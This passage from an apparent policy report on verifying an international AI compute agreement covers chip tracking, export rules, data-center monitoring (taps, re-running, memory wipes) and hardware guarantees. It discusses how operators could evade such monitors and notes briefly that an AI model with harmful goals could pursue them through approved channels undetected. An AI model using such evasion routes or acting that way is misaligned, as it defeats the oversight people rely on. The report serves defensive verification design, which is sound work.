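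This result is about value for money in enforcing US export controls, which cover buyers scattered across the world. A joint project might have only a few large sites, and an inspector could check all of a member's holdings in one trip. Inspections could then be better value than they are in the simulations, though nobody has done the calculation for such a project.

The study also leaves open whether either method would find enough chips to meet a readiness condition, since a method can find more chips per dollar than its rival and still miss most of them. CSET expects location checks to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but says the amount of smuggling they would deter is unknowable. The members would have to choose a required detection probability without good evidence that either method could reach it across a whole country.

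Some critics doubt that location is worth measuring. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server. An American firm might be using it for cloud services, or a middleman linked to China might be using it, along with many others, to train a model. The example shows that even knowing the location of every chip in the world would not reveal which ones were training a forbidden model. The article also argues that tracking at scale is infeasible, but CSET's findings and Nvidia's own tool make that claim harder to defend.

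### Export rules as a system of tiers

The US came close to running its own tiered system. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, sorted countries into three groups. The US and 18 close allies could get chips with few restrictions. Arms-embargoed countries such as China could get almost none. Most other countries faced a cap of about 50,000 H100s each through 2027, although BIS-approved data center operators could import more if they met security and reporting standards. The rule also required licenses to export the weights of some of the most advanced models.

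At the H100 speed given earlier, 50,000 H100s would need about 19 months for a training run of 10^27 FLOP, the threshold in Forethought's plan. The cap would therefore have slowed such a run but not prevented it. A country's group depended on its relations with the US, and no clause moved a country up a group as verification improved.

The rule was never properly tested. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, exporters did not have to comply with most of it until May 15, 2025. That same month, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The episode shows that a government can write a detailed tier system, but not whether the caps would have worked.

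A year later, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case review of applications to export certain chips to China, which BIS had previously expected to refuse. Among other conditions, an exporter may send China and Macau no more than half as many units of a product as it ships to customers for use in the US. The company that receives the chips must also screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote use. BIS can check the volume limit against the exporter's sales records, but the limit on remote use depends on the recipient's own screening.

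Remote use had been a large gap in the rules, because a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could rent the same chip in another country. A law firm's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), recounts BIS's conclusion in 2009, repeated in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export.

BIS (2026) presented its November 2026 rule as a way to close this route. The rule requires exporters to get a license if they know that a data center will provide "significant" computing power to companies that are based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or whose ultimate parent is. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic.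 An H100 scores nearly 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, that many would take more than a century to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP.

The rule adds up the chips across linked data centers, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a large service into many small ones. Operators that were already above the threshold have 90 days from November 19, or until February 17, 2027, to get a license. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that data centers and exporters must investigate their customers, including indirect ownership and control. BIS has set a strict limit, but it relies largely on private companies to tell it whom the limit covers.

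The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying US-based buyers. Smugglers can route chips through such countries, and the license requirement lets BIS impose conditions before the chips leave. The rule also formally cancels most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export category for model weights. A joint project that wanted to control weights therefore could not simply adopt the current US system.

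The November rule restored license requirements for another group of countries, which includes the Gulf states. A year earlier, in November 2025, the Commerce Department had authorized G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, its counterpart in Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements. These authorizations are closer than a general export rule to what a joint project might offer an applicant, because each has a named operator, a fixed limit on chips and continuing duties. But the limit is high enough that, if each chip did the work of two and a half H100s, either company could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about eleven months.

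All of this depends on US government decisions. Within two years the US wrote a worldwide tier system, abandoned it, opened a route for some sales to China, and tightened the rules for rented computing. If a joint project relied on US licenses, its checks could change for reasons unrelated to the project. It would do better to write the conditions it needs into its own membership agreement and treat US enforcement as extra help.

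### The Chip Security Act

BIS can attach location checks to individual licenses, but no US law yet requires them for advanced chips in general. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require them, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes two main requirements in the original version: advanced chips would need a "chip security mechanism" before export, and exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorized use.

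Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. It gives the Secretary of Commerce a year, up from 180 days in the original bill, to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The mechanism must use techniques "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment." Commerce can choose among about four kinds, including on-site audits and ping-based verification.

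That phrase resembles a small readiness condition with a deadline. The standard refers to what is feasible on the day the bill becomes law, so companies could not put off the duty by waiting for better technology. This requirement would not cover a better method that appeared six months later. Much would depend on what officials accepted as feasible.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had readily agreed in private talks that the company could do the tracking, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not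 respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

The two sides may have had different tasks in mind. Critics of the original deadline pointed out to Transformer that redesigning a chip typically takes two to three years. But newer Nvidia chips already contain the keys that timing-based location checks require, and a software rollout could take as little as six months, by one IAPS estimate. CSET's assessment and Nvidia's November announcement both suggest that rough location checks are feasible now, but neither shows that the checks would withstand a determined government. Industry groups also worry that foreign customers may distrust tracked chips and buy from competitors such as Huawei.

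The Chip Security Act has not yet become law. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to put three export-control measures aimed at China into the annual defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). In November, the Chip Security Act was still under consideration for the Senate's version. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Rehman expected the final text in December. If the president signed it at the end of that month with the one-year deadline intact, the requirement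 would be due by the end of 2027.

### What gets past the current system

Smuggling gives some idea of how well the older tools have worked. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If all of them performed like H100s and could be connected, they could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in a little over two months. Indictments and press investigations have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which is a minimum for the total number of schemes.

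Nobody knows how far above that minimum the true figure is. Feldgoise says it matters a great deal whether 50% or 90% of smuggling is hidden. Epoch AI found evidence for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, so the total would be about 600,000 if 50% is hidden and about 3 million if 90% is. Three million is well above the top of Epoch AI's own range, but the example shows why a count of known cases is a poor guide to the detection probability.

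BIS has few resources for this work. It relies on trade and license data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and visits abroad. In AI Frontiers' article, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress says that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the initial export. Avellar describes its budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027, which Avellar thinks would still leave a gap. These limits are one reason the study discusses private auditors, although BIS has no system for accrediting them yet.

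These failures are evidence against relying on declarations and licenses alone. They are weaker evidence about signal timing, which few exported chips have had to support so far. A joint project is also different because a member state can't close down and vanish as a reseller who diverts chips can, and it has other privileges to lose. But a state can order its customs officers, police and engineers to help with the deception, and the smuggling record gives no reason to expect the older tools to cope with that.

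### Whistleblowers and outside assessors

People who work on a project can report things that chip checks cannot detect, such as a training run with a forbidden purpose. Suppose each person who knows about a violation independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance of at least one report that year is 63% if 200 people know and about 10% if 20 people know.

Assuming that people decide independently whether to report makes whistleblowing look more reliable than it is. A government can choose loyal staff and punish the first person who talks, which discourages all the others. A joint project could offer rewards, legal help and asylum to people who report violations, but it could not know in advance how many would take the risk, so it would be hard to certify that a whistleblower program had reached, say, an 80% detection probability.

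Outside assessors can examine a developer without waiting for someone to come forward. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to that of employees. Anthropic, which compared them to the examiners who work inside banks, cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Those assessors also publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

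A joint project could use the same arrangement to reassure its members about its own conduct. Assessors chosen by several governments could confirm that paying members were getting the promised model, or that a finished training run matched its description. That would make it harder for the project's founders to keep the best results for themselves.

The arrangement would be harder to apply to a suspicious member's laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let in the assessors, who study systems the companies have shown them. A government could offer equally good access to its declared laboratory while running another elsewhere. These arrangements are also only weeks old, so little is known about what happens when an assessor and a company seriously disagree about what to publish.

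### Privileges these tools could support

Use of a model through an interface is the easiest privilege to support, because the project mainly needs to check who is asking for it. Customer and ownership searches can do much of this checking. They will miss some false identities, but the deterrence threshold is relatively low because the project can withdraw the privilege quickly.

The project could also offer members computing time at a project site now, because it controls the building and doesn't need a foreign government's permission to count the chips or examine the jobs members run. Embedded assessors could check that the project's staff apply the rules evenly and don't copy members' confidential work. The main limit is that a member may object to outsiders reading its code or data, in which case the project could refuse the job or restrict its size.

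Chips on a member's own soil are harder to verify, but a low cap on their number makes the problem manageable. A site with 20,000 H100s running without a break would need about four years to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP. Inspectors could therefore rule out such a run within the next year by confirming how many chips were there, without knowing what each one was doing. Random visits can establish the count, and between visits, timing-based location checks could show whether chips had left the region.

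The cap would need to count any computing power the member rented elsewhere, as the November rule does for linked data centers. It would also need to fall as training methods improved. A cap on declared chips would not limit hidden ones, including chips made outside US control, which US licenses and Nvidia's software don't cover. The project could reasonably offer capped sites first to states whose stocks are small and whose imports are easy to trace. Even then, a cap aimed at large training runs would not stop a member from using a small number of chips to run a harmful model.

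Current tools are not enough to justify giving members large, uncapped clusters, full copies of the weights or the most valuable training methods. They can show where chips are and who holds them, but not what the chips compute. A member licensed for 100,000 H100s could declare every chip, welcome surprise inspections and answer every ping on time, yet still start a forbidden training run on the first day and finish it in nine or ten months with every chip in its declared location.

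## What monitoring added to existing data centers could support next

To catch such a run, the project would need a record of what the chips were computing. Retrofit monitoring means adding devices to an existing data center to produce that record, without replacing the chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, by Naci Cankaya, describes one design in detail. The design assumes two rival governments that distrust each other's electronics as much as they distrust each other's promises. It is a working draft, and some of its parts do not exist yet.

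### One request, from cable to verdict

Suppose a member may use a data center to run approved models but not to train new ones. Developers call running a finished model inference. When a user sends the model a question, the checks would work like this:

1. The question enters the building through an optical cable. A glass splitter sends a copy of the light to a network tap, which turns each batch of data into a hash, a short code that serves as a fingerprint. Changing one letter of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data.
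2. The tap sends only the hashes to the verifier. The model's answer leaves through the same cable, and the tap hashes that too.
3. The operator stores the original data, along with a manifest stating what each batch contained and which model produced it. The operator also recomputes the hashes, to confirm that the tap is sending nothing else.
4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and asks for the originals. The operator can't substitute more innocent data, because the hashes would not match.
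5. The operator loads the originals into a sealed group of computers in its own building. The operator, the verifier and a third party have each supplied some of these computers. Each party's machines run the declared model on the stored question, compare the result with the stored answer, and check that the model is on the approved list.
6. The computers compare verdicts. If they agree, they release a short result, such as a list of the hashes that passed. If they disagree, nothing leaves the sealed group and the two sides investigate.

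The operator doesn't know which records the verifier will pick, so it has to keep truthful records of everything. The verifier can also re-examine old records with better software, and a cheating operator would need to guess what that software will detect.

The sealed group needs computers from several parties because nobody knows how to prove that a complex chip hasn't been sabotaged. According to *A system overview*, nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Re-running a large model may still require fast AI chips that nobody trusts. In that case, a small, simple computer gives the fast chip the question but withholds the operator's claimed answer, so a rigged chip can't copy it.

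Network taps are ordinary equipment. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange company, used 60 devices in Frankfurt to capture and timestamp trading traffic. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that tapping the cables between a data center and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data center's price. For the $10.8 billion cluster that Abecassis and colleagues project for 2027, 0.01% is about $1 million. The new problem is building a tap that two rivals can both rely on. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a tap in which processors that are not mutually trusted compute the same hashes and check each other's results.

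Inference is easier to monitor this way than training. A few hundred chips can hold a model and answer questions by themselves, so the taps only have to record the questions, the answers and some files. A large training run needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. The verifier could treat the whole cluster as one unit and tap only its external cables, or tap the internal cables, which carry far more data. Cankaya expects that internal taps will need to be introduced gradually. Baker and colleagues add that the strongest kind would need redesigned hardware next to the chips, which would make it less of a retrofit.

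### How many records to check

Suppose a fraction *f* of the records break the rules and the verifier checks *n* of them at random. The chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

| Records checked | Chance of catching a 1% violation | Chance of catching a 0.1% violation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Practically certain | 95% |

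The number of checks a verifier needs does not depend on the total number of records. *A system overview* uses the example of 200,000 chips answering 17 billion requests a day. A verifier there would need about 3,000 checks to catch a violation affecting 0.1% of records, the same as at a site with a million requests a day.

But the number of records involved can be a poor measure of how serious a violation is. A secret training job could use 10% of a site's computing power but send out so little data that it accounts for only one record in 100,000. Checking 3,000 records would have only a 3% chance of finding it. If the verifier instead picked records in proportion to the computing power behind them, *f* would be 10%, and 29 checks would have a 95% chance of finding it.

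No one can hide a large training run in a tiny share of a site's computing, because the run would take too long. At a site with 100,000 H100s, someone who diverted 10% of the chips would need about eight years to complete 10^27 FLOP, and someone who diverted 1% would need about 80 years. The project could therefore enforce a rule against large runs with a few dozen well-chosen checks. It would need thousands or even millions of checks to enforce rules against small uses of a model, such as getting help with a weapon.

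These figures assume that the verifier's choices are unpredictable and that the taps recorded everything before the verifier chose. Most importantly, they assume that the taps cover every chip and that checking a bad record reveals that it is bad. If re-running exposes only half of the bad records, 300 checks catch a 1% violation 78% of the time instead of 95%. If the violation happens on untapped chips, no number of checks will catch it.

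It is fairly easy to confirm that a record came from an approved model, because the model either matches the list or doesn't. An unfamiliar program is harder to judge because it might be training a model under another name. Baker and colleagues say the problems that still need research include how to test for code and data designed to fool this kind of partial re-running.

### Getting the same answer twice

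Re-running a model may not reproduce its answer, even when nobody has cheated. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions matters. For example, a machine that keeps three digits would calculate 100 + 0.4 as 100, then add another 0.4 and still get 100. If it started with 0.4 + 0.4, it would get 0.8, and adding 100 would give 101. An AI chip does billions of such additions, and a small difference in one can change the next word the model writes.

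According to *A system overview*, the operator can make a model's output reproducible by recording the exact weights, the type of chip, the software versions, how the model was split across chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment. Cankaya used such information to exactly reproduce the output of Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model, by simulating the order of the additions in software. The simulation was a proof of concept and not built for speed.

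Another method, DiFR, tolerates small differences and tests statistically whether the answer could have come from the declared model. It requires less of the operator, but the tolerance leaves some room to hide data in the answers.

One reader of the draft objected that exact re-running would require all the data center's software to behave identically every time, and that any update could break it. If monitored chips became slow and awkward, honest work would move elsewhere along with the forbidden work. Cankaya replied that most inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek designed the inference code for its V4 model to do so. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step depends on everything the model has learned so far. Cankaya agreed that training is a different problem and suggested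 checking inference first and auditing finished models until training checks are ready.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the sealed computers. They let the verifier confirm mathematically that a computation happened as claimed, without seeing the data. Producing them is slow. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Random sampling would help, because only some requests would need a proof. By the draft's calculation, 100 chips out of the 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed that day, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many chips for the same assurance, if proving time keeps rising at the rate measured for zkLLM. But researchers have not yet worked out how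 to reproduce the rounding of AI chips inside such a proof.

### Power meters, memory wipes and guards

Taps record what goes in and out of a group of chips, but a secret job might produce very little traffic until it finishes. Power meters can help detect such a job while it runs. If the declared jobs at a site should draw 70 megawatts and the meters read 100, the declared jobs don't account for the other 30.

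Enforcing a rule against large training runs doesn't require very precise power meters. At roughly one kilowatt per H100, a site with 100,000 chips draws 100 megawatts. An error of 10% could conceal about 10,000 chips, which would need eight years to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP. The verifier also has to know how much power the declared jobs should use, which Baker and colleagues treat as an unsolved problem. If an operator declares a job that runs inefficiently, the verifier must be able to tell whether that job really used the extra power.

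A secret training job also needs space to store its partly trained model, and a memory wipe takes that space away. The verifier sends the machine a starting number, which the machine uses to calculate enough filler data to occupy its entire memory. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and allows too little time to recalculate them. If the answers are correct and prompt, the memory must hold the filler and almost nothing else.

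*Memory Wipes*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, reports tests of this method. Amodo wiped more than 1,900 megabytes of the 2-gigabyte memory on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer. It then tested Nvidia H200s, allowing a thousandth of a second for each reply. The machine's main processor could calculate about 41,000 hashes in that time. Amodo therefore designed the filler for that processor's memory so that recalculating any requested piece would take at least 65,536 hashes.

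Amodo scaled up the results to estimate wipe times for one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system. Wiping the working memory would take about 43 minutes, or 3% of the machine's time if done daily. Including the disks, which write slowly, would raise that to about 24 hours, or 14% of the machine's time if done weekly. This is a strong reason to keep disks outside the monitored group. Amodo expects to leave less than about a gigabyte unwiped, but even small remainders could add up across thousands of machines.

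All of these devices depend on people guarding the building, because the operator could otherwise add a cable that bypasses the taps or swap in a meter that gives false readings. The draft calls for constant monitoring of the cables, the perimeter, and everyone who enters, along with random inspections of the equipment. This part could also start soonest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately if the operator let them in.

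Guards and sensors would also have to stop data from leaving by unusual routes, such as radio signals or the power lines. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to hold such leaks below about a kilobit per second, but not to eliminate them. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would take about 250 years to leak, but a ten-kilobyte description of a new training method would take 80 seconds. Monitoring could therefore protect weights much better than ideas. Such leaks matter to the operator as well, because the verifier's machines in the sealed group will handle the operator's secrets.

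### The pilots

Amodo Design is building a small version of the re-running system, with network taps and DiFR on a rack of H200s. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the equipment but gives no detection rates. The memory-wipe tests are more informative so far, partly because Amodo published a correction after its first figures for the wipe time left out part of a security requirement.

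Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a pilot with two servers of eight H100s each, inside a government-funded research institute that runs real workloads on its machines. Over 18 months, Lucid will try to verify where the chips are, what they are doing, and which model is loaded. It will compare a signed list of jobs with power readings and network measurements, and use the chips' built-in security features. Unlike Cankaya's approach, Lucid's does not store the full network traffic.

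The institute also runs the red team, the group that tries to defeat the system. It writes its own test plan, which Lucid does not review in advance, and the results will be published whether or not they are favorable to Lucid. The targets include estimating the amount of computing from power use to within 10% (the error assumed above) and detecting when someone moves the chips or when network traffic exceeds an agreed limit. Lucid must fix every serious security flaw found in testing.

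These are better terms than a company would get from a demonstration it ran by itself. But Lucid announced them at the start of the project, before it had results. It also concedes that sixteen chips are not a frontier cluster, that nobody has solved how to scale up to 100,000, and that its system is not good enough for a treaty. The hardest parts of scaling up are the number of devices and proving that workers have installed each one correctly.

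According to Amodo's progress review of the field, which Lucid Computing summarizes, the algorithms for re-running have advanced considerably, but the security of the re-running servers, the installation of taps and the physical security of sites are not on track. At the time of the review, nobody had started trying to defeat the re-running method. These gaps matter more to a joint project than the progress on algorithms, since a member could exploit a badly installed tap however good the algorithms were.

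### Weeks, years or half a decade

Published estimates of how soon retrofit monitoring could be ready range from weeks to several years. Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates measure different things.

Harack and colleagues made their forecast of "a few years" in a 2025 report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In the summary, they judge that rules on data center computing can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious work. They assumed, pessimistically, that developers could spread training across many small sites, that algorithms might improve quickly, and that the rules would cover even secret military and intelligence work. Their estimate includes the time needed to develop and install the equipment and make it acceptable to governments.

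The AI Futures Project's Plan A has a shorter timetable, which Astral Codex Ten reports as one to two years to develop the monitoring technology. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends the plan rather than predicting it. It assumes that the two most important governments have decided to act, which removes much of the delay that Harack and colleagues allow for. An early goal is also narrower, since equipment that confirms chips are doing only inference need not verify every detail of a training run. The AI Futures Project still lists building that equipment as unfinished work.

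Cankaya's draft makes deployment within weeks or months a design requirement, not a forecast. The requirement rules out parts that need new factories or unproven technology, so that workers could install the system quickly once engineers had finished and tested it.

All three figures could therefore be right. Engineers might need two years to develop a system and a few months to install it, and governments might take another year or two to test it and agree on the rules. The Lucid pilot suggests that testing alone could be slow, because it covers only sixteen chips and lasts 18 months, which is most of Plan A's development period. One to two years looks optimistic for a system that rival states would trust with their most important data centers, though it may be realistic for a first version among friendly members.

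Each of these timelines starts only when someone funds the work. On July 28, 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, according to Amodo Design. If a well-funded effort began in January 2027, the technology would arrive in 2028 or 2029 by Plan A's estimate, and the five years in the Oxford Martin report would end in early 2032.

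### Privileges that monitored sites could support

The first new privilege could be running a large cluster only for inference. Current tools support a cap of perhaps 20,000 H100s. With monitoring added to existing data centers, the project might raise the cap to 100,000 if the checks had at least a 95% chance of detecting, within 60 days, any unapproved job that used a tenth of the site's computing power.

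In 60 days, such a job would complete about 2% of a run of 10^27 FLOP, or about a fifth if the member diverted the entire site, so the project would have time to respond. The condition requires only 29 random checks weighted by computing. Most of the work would be showing that the checks justify that confidence: that the taps cover every cable, the meters are accurate, and re-running can identify a training job.

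Larger training runs at monitored sites would come later because they depend on methods for checking training. Before those methods are ready, the project could allow somewhat larger runs if the member kept the new model inside the monitored site until auditors had examined it.

Shared experiments could start earlier at a site the members ran together. Harack and colleagues rate agreements to pool resources as verifiable even today, because joint institutions normally let their members see how the resources are used. Retrofit monitoring would also let members work with secret information. For example, two members could test a model on confidential data from both, and the sealed computers could confirm that the agreed program produced the result without showing either member the other's data.

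A guarded site could also hold model weights for members to use. The taps would help slow a theft as well as detect it, because the project could limit how fast data left the building. At a limit of 10 megabytes per second, a thief who could use the whole connection would need about 28 hours to copy a one-terabyte model. If random re-running confirmed that 99.9% of the outgoing data consisted of genuine answers, the thief could use only the remaining 0.1%, and the copy would take more than three years, which would give the guards time to find the leak.

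Monitoring added to existing data centers would do little to open up members' access to full copies of the weights or the best training methods, since both can be taken off the monitored site.

### Faults, misjudgments and hidden sites

Innocent faults make the sampling less decisive. Suppose that software errors cause 0.1% of honest records to fail, and that a cheating operator breaks the rules in another 0.1%. A verifier who checked 3,000 records would expect three failures from an honest operator and six from a cheating one. If the members investigated whenever they found six or more failures, they would investigate an honest operator after about 8% of audits and miss a cheating one about 45% of the time.

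If 30,000 records were checked, the expected numbers would be 30 and 60, and a threshold of 45 would reduce both kinds of error to roughly 2% or less. But this works only if the members know the normal rate of faults and the operator can't raise it on purpose. *A system overview* proposes testing the system to learn which faults are typical, and agreeing in advance on how much more an operator must disclose after each failure. It leaves that procedure for others to design.

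The problem is worse when software has to judge what someone used a model for. The draft proposes using AI systems to look for banned uses, but these systems will miss some and flag some permitted uses. One reader warned that a cheat could hide among the false alarms until the verifiers learned to ignore them. A joint project could avoid some of these mistakes by starting with rules that require little judgment, such as a list of approved models and a limit on training.

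Another reader pointed out that the design assumes the cheater is a government that fears getting caught. An AI model with its own harmful goals might pursue them through approved channels, and its traffic would still match the hashes.

Undeclared sites remain the largest gap. Cankaya's design and Lucid's pilot both leave them out of scope. Plan A would address them by restricting new chips to licensed customers and tracing old ones through the records of Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of Nvidia's chips. Even so, the plan, as quoted in a discussion hosted by AI Futures Project, estimates that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing if it began a year before the deal. The median estimate for a secret project is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for the chance of discovery. At the speed assumed earlier, that many chips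 could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in less than three weeks, and none of the data would pass through a tap.

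## What must wait for security features built into new chips

Nobody can attach a network tap to a data center they haven't found, but a monitor inside a chip would stay with it, even at a hidden site. Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features in or beside an AI chip that report on or limit its use. A hidden chip might send no reports, but its designers could make it stop working unless the members of a joint project regularly renewed its permission to run.

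*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms. Inspections and basic power monitoring can work today. The least mature mechanisms include those that a treaty between rivals would need most, such as secure counters of a chip's operations and built-in off-switches.

### What AI chips contain today

Nvidia's H100 already has some of the necessary features. When the chip switches on, secure boot checks that its firmware (its basic software) carries an approved digital signature, which makes it harder for an owner to substitute an altered version. Nvidia also builds a secret key into the chip during manufacturing, which the chip uses to sign messages about its identity and software. The chip also counts its operations and measures its power use. Ansari considers these counters weak protection against a determined cheat, because Nvidia designed them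 for finding faults and firmware can access them.

Confidential computing lets two parties use a chip together without showing each other their secrets. Suppose a joint project wants to test a member's model with questions about biological weapons, but neither side wants to reveal its material to the other. Both sides first read and approve a test program, then encrypt the model and the questions so that only that program, on that chip, can open them. The chip runs the program in isolation, releases only the score, and signs a statement that the approved program produced it. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software.

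The same features could produce workload certificates, which are signed records of what a chip has done. A certificate might confirm, for example, that a particular program and dataset produced a particular model. Baker and colleagues note that developers have already released a limited version. A full version would also have to stop the chip's owner from deleting an inconvenient certificate or never creating it.

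Early confidential computing on AI chips covered one chip at a time. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced at the CES trade show in 2026, encrypts the connections among 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors in a single rack, VentureBeat reports. But a cluster of 100,000 chips would fill nearly 1,400 of these racks, and a verifier would need a reliable way to combine their records. In the 2025 talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne described the existing tools as a patchwork and argued that governments can't base an agreement on them until somebody writes precise standards for what the tools must do.

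### Protection against a state

Companies developed these features for commercial customers, who face weaker attackers than a treaty would. A bank that rents a chip may worry about a dishonest employee at the cloud company. In a joint project, the suspected attacker might be a government that controls the building and has its own laboratories and years of access to the chips.

Recent findings give little reason to think that today's products would withstand this. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a press report from late 2025, describes how researchers used physical access to servers to undermine confidential computing from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies. They also found several cases of individual researchers with small budgets defeating leading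 companies' protections.

Some products have become more secure. People used to break the restrictions on iPhones routinely, but publicly known methods now work only on phones with software several years out of date. Chipmakers can also fix some flaws with an update, but flaws in the hardware itself usually require a new chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s, roughly the number of data center chips Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion.

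A state can use confidential computing now for tasks where a failure would do limited harm, such as a test among friendly members, but relying on it to verify a rival's compliance would be reckless. Ansari argues that a treaty should require that tampering be reliably detectable, as in nuclear inspections, because no chip can be made tamper-proof. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) are the most detailed proposal for meeting that standard.

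### From a chip's record to a certificate

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip, or a small group of them, in an enclosure with a second, simpler chip. This "guarantee processor" would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, so it could see the data and instructions going in and out. Its design would be public, so any government could check it for hidden functions.

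Suppose a member has 100,000 of these chips, each as fast as an H100, and has agreed not to train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP. In a year the chips could perform about 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP, so their number alone doesn't show that the member kept its promise.

As the member trains a model, each guarantee processor counts the operations its chip performs and attaches a signed receipt to the result before passing it to the next chip. The receipt records how much computation went into the result and where that computation came from. The origin matters because many chips reuse each other's results. If chip A does 5 units of work and sends the result to B and C, which each add 3, the true total is 11. Adding the totals from B and C would count A's work twice and give 16.

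When training finishes, the processors trace the receipts back to the model's random starting point and add them up. Suppose the total is 6 × 10^26 FLOP. The member may not want to reveal this, so the processors replace the detailed receipts with a certificate that the model took less than 10^27 FLOP. They also account for the rest of the year's computing. If the chips performed 5 × 10^26 operations answering users' questions and stood idle for the equivalent of 1.6 × 10^26, no computing time is left for a secret training run.

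The verifier then reads one short statement that the declared model stayed under the limit and another that the chips' other work did not contribute to a model above it. To trust these statements, the verifier checks that the signatures are valid, the chips are on the project's register, and the chips ran an approved version of the checking software. Inspectors examine a random sample of enclosures for damage.

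A member could still get around this process by doing part of the training on unregistered chips and bringing in the results disguised as ordinary training data. Petrie and colleagues think designers can probably solve this, but they haven't shown a complete solution. They also concede that some rules depend on facts a chip can't observe. For instance, a search for security flaws looks the same whether the user plans to repair or exploit them.

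### The enclosure

The certificate is worth little if the member can open the device's enclosure and extract the signing key. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two levels of protection. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it, which may be enough if they visit often and the members can wait for the result. A tamper-responsive enclosure reacts immediately. One version has a mesh of fine conductors in its walls, and a break in the mesh changes its electrical properties. The device could then erase its keys or permanently disable the AI chip.

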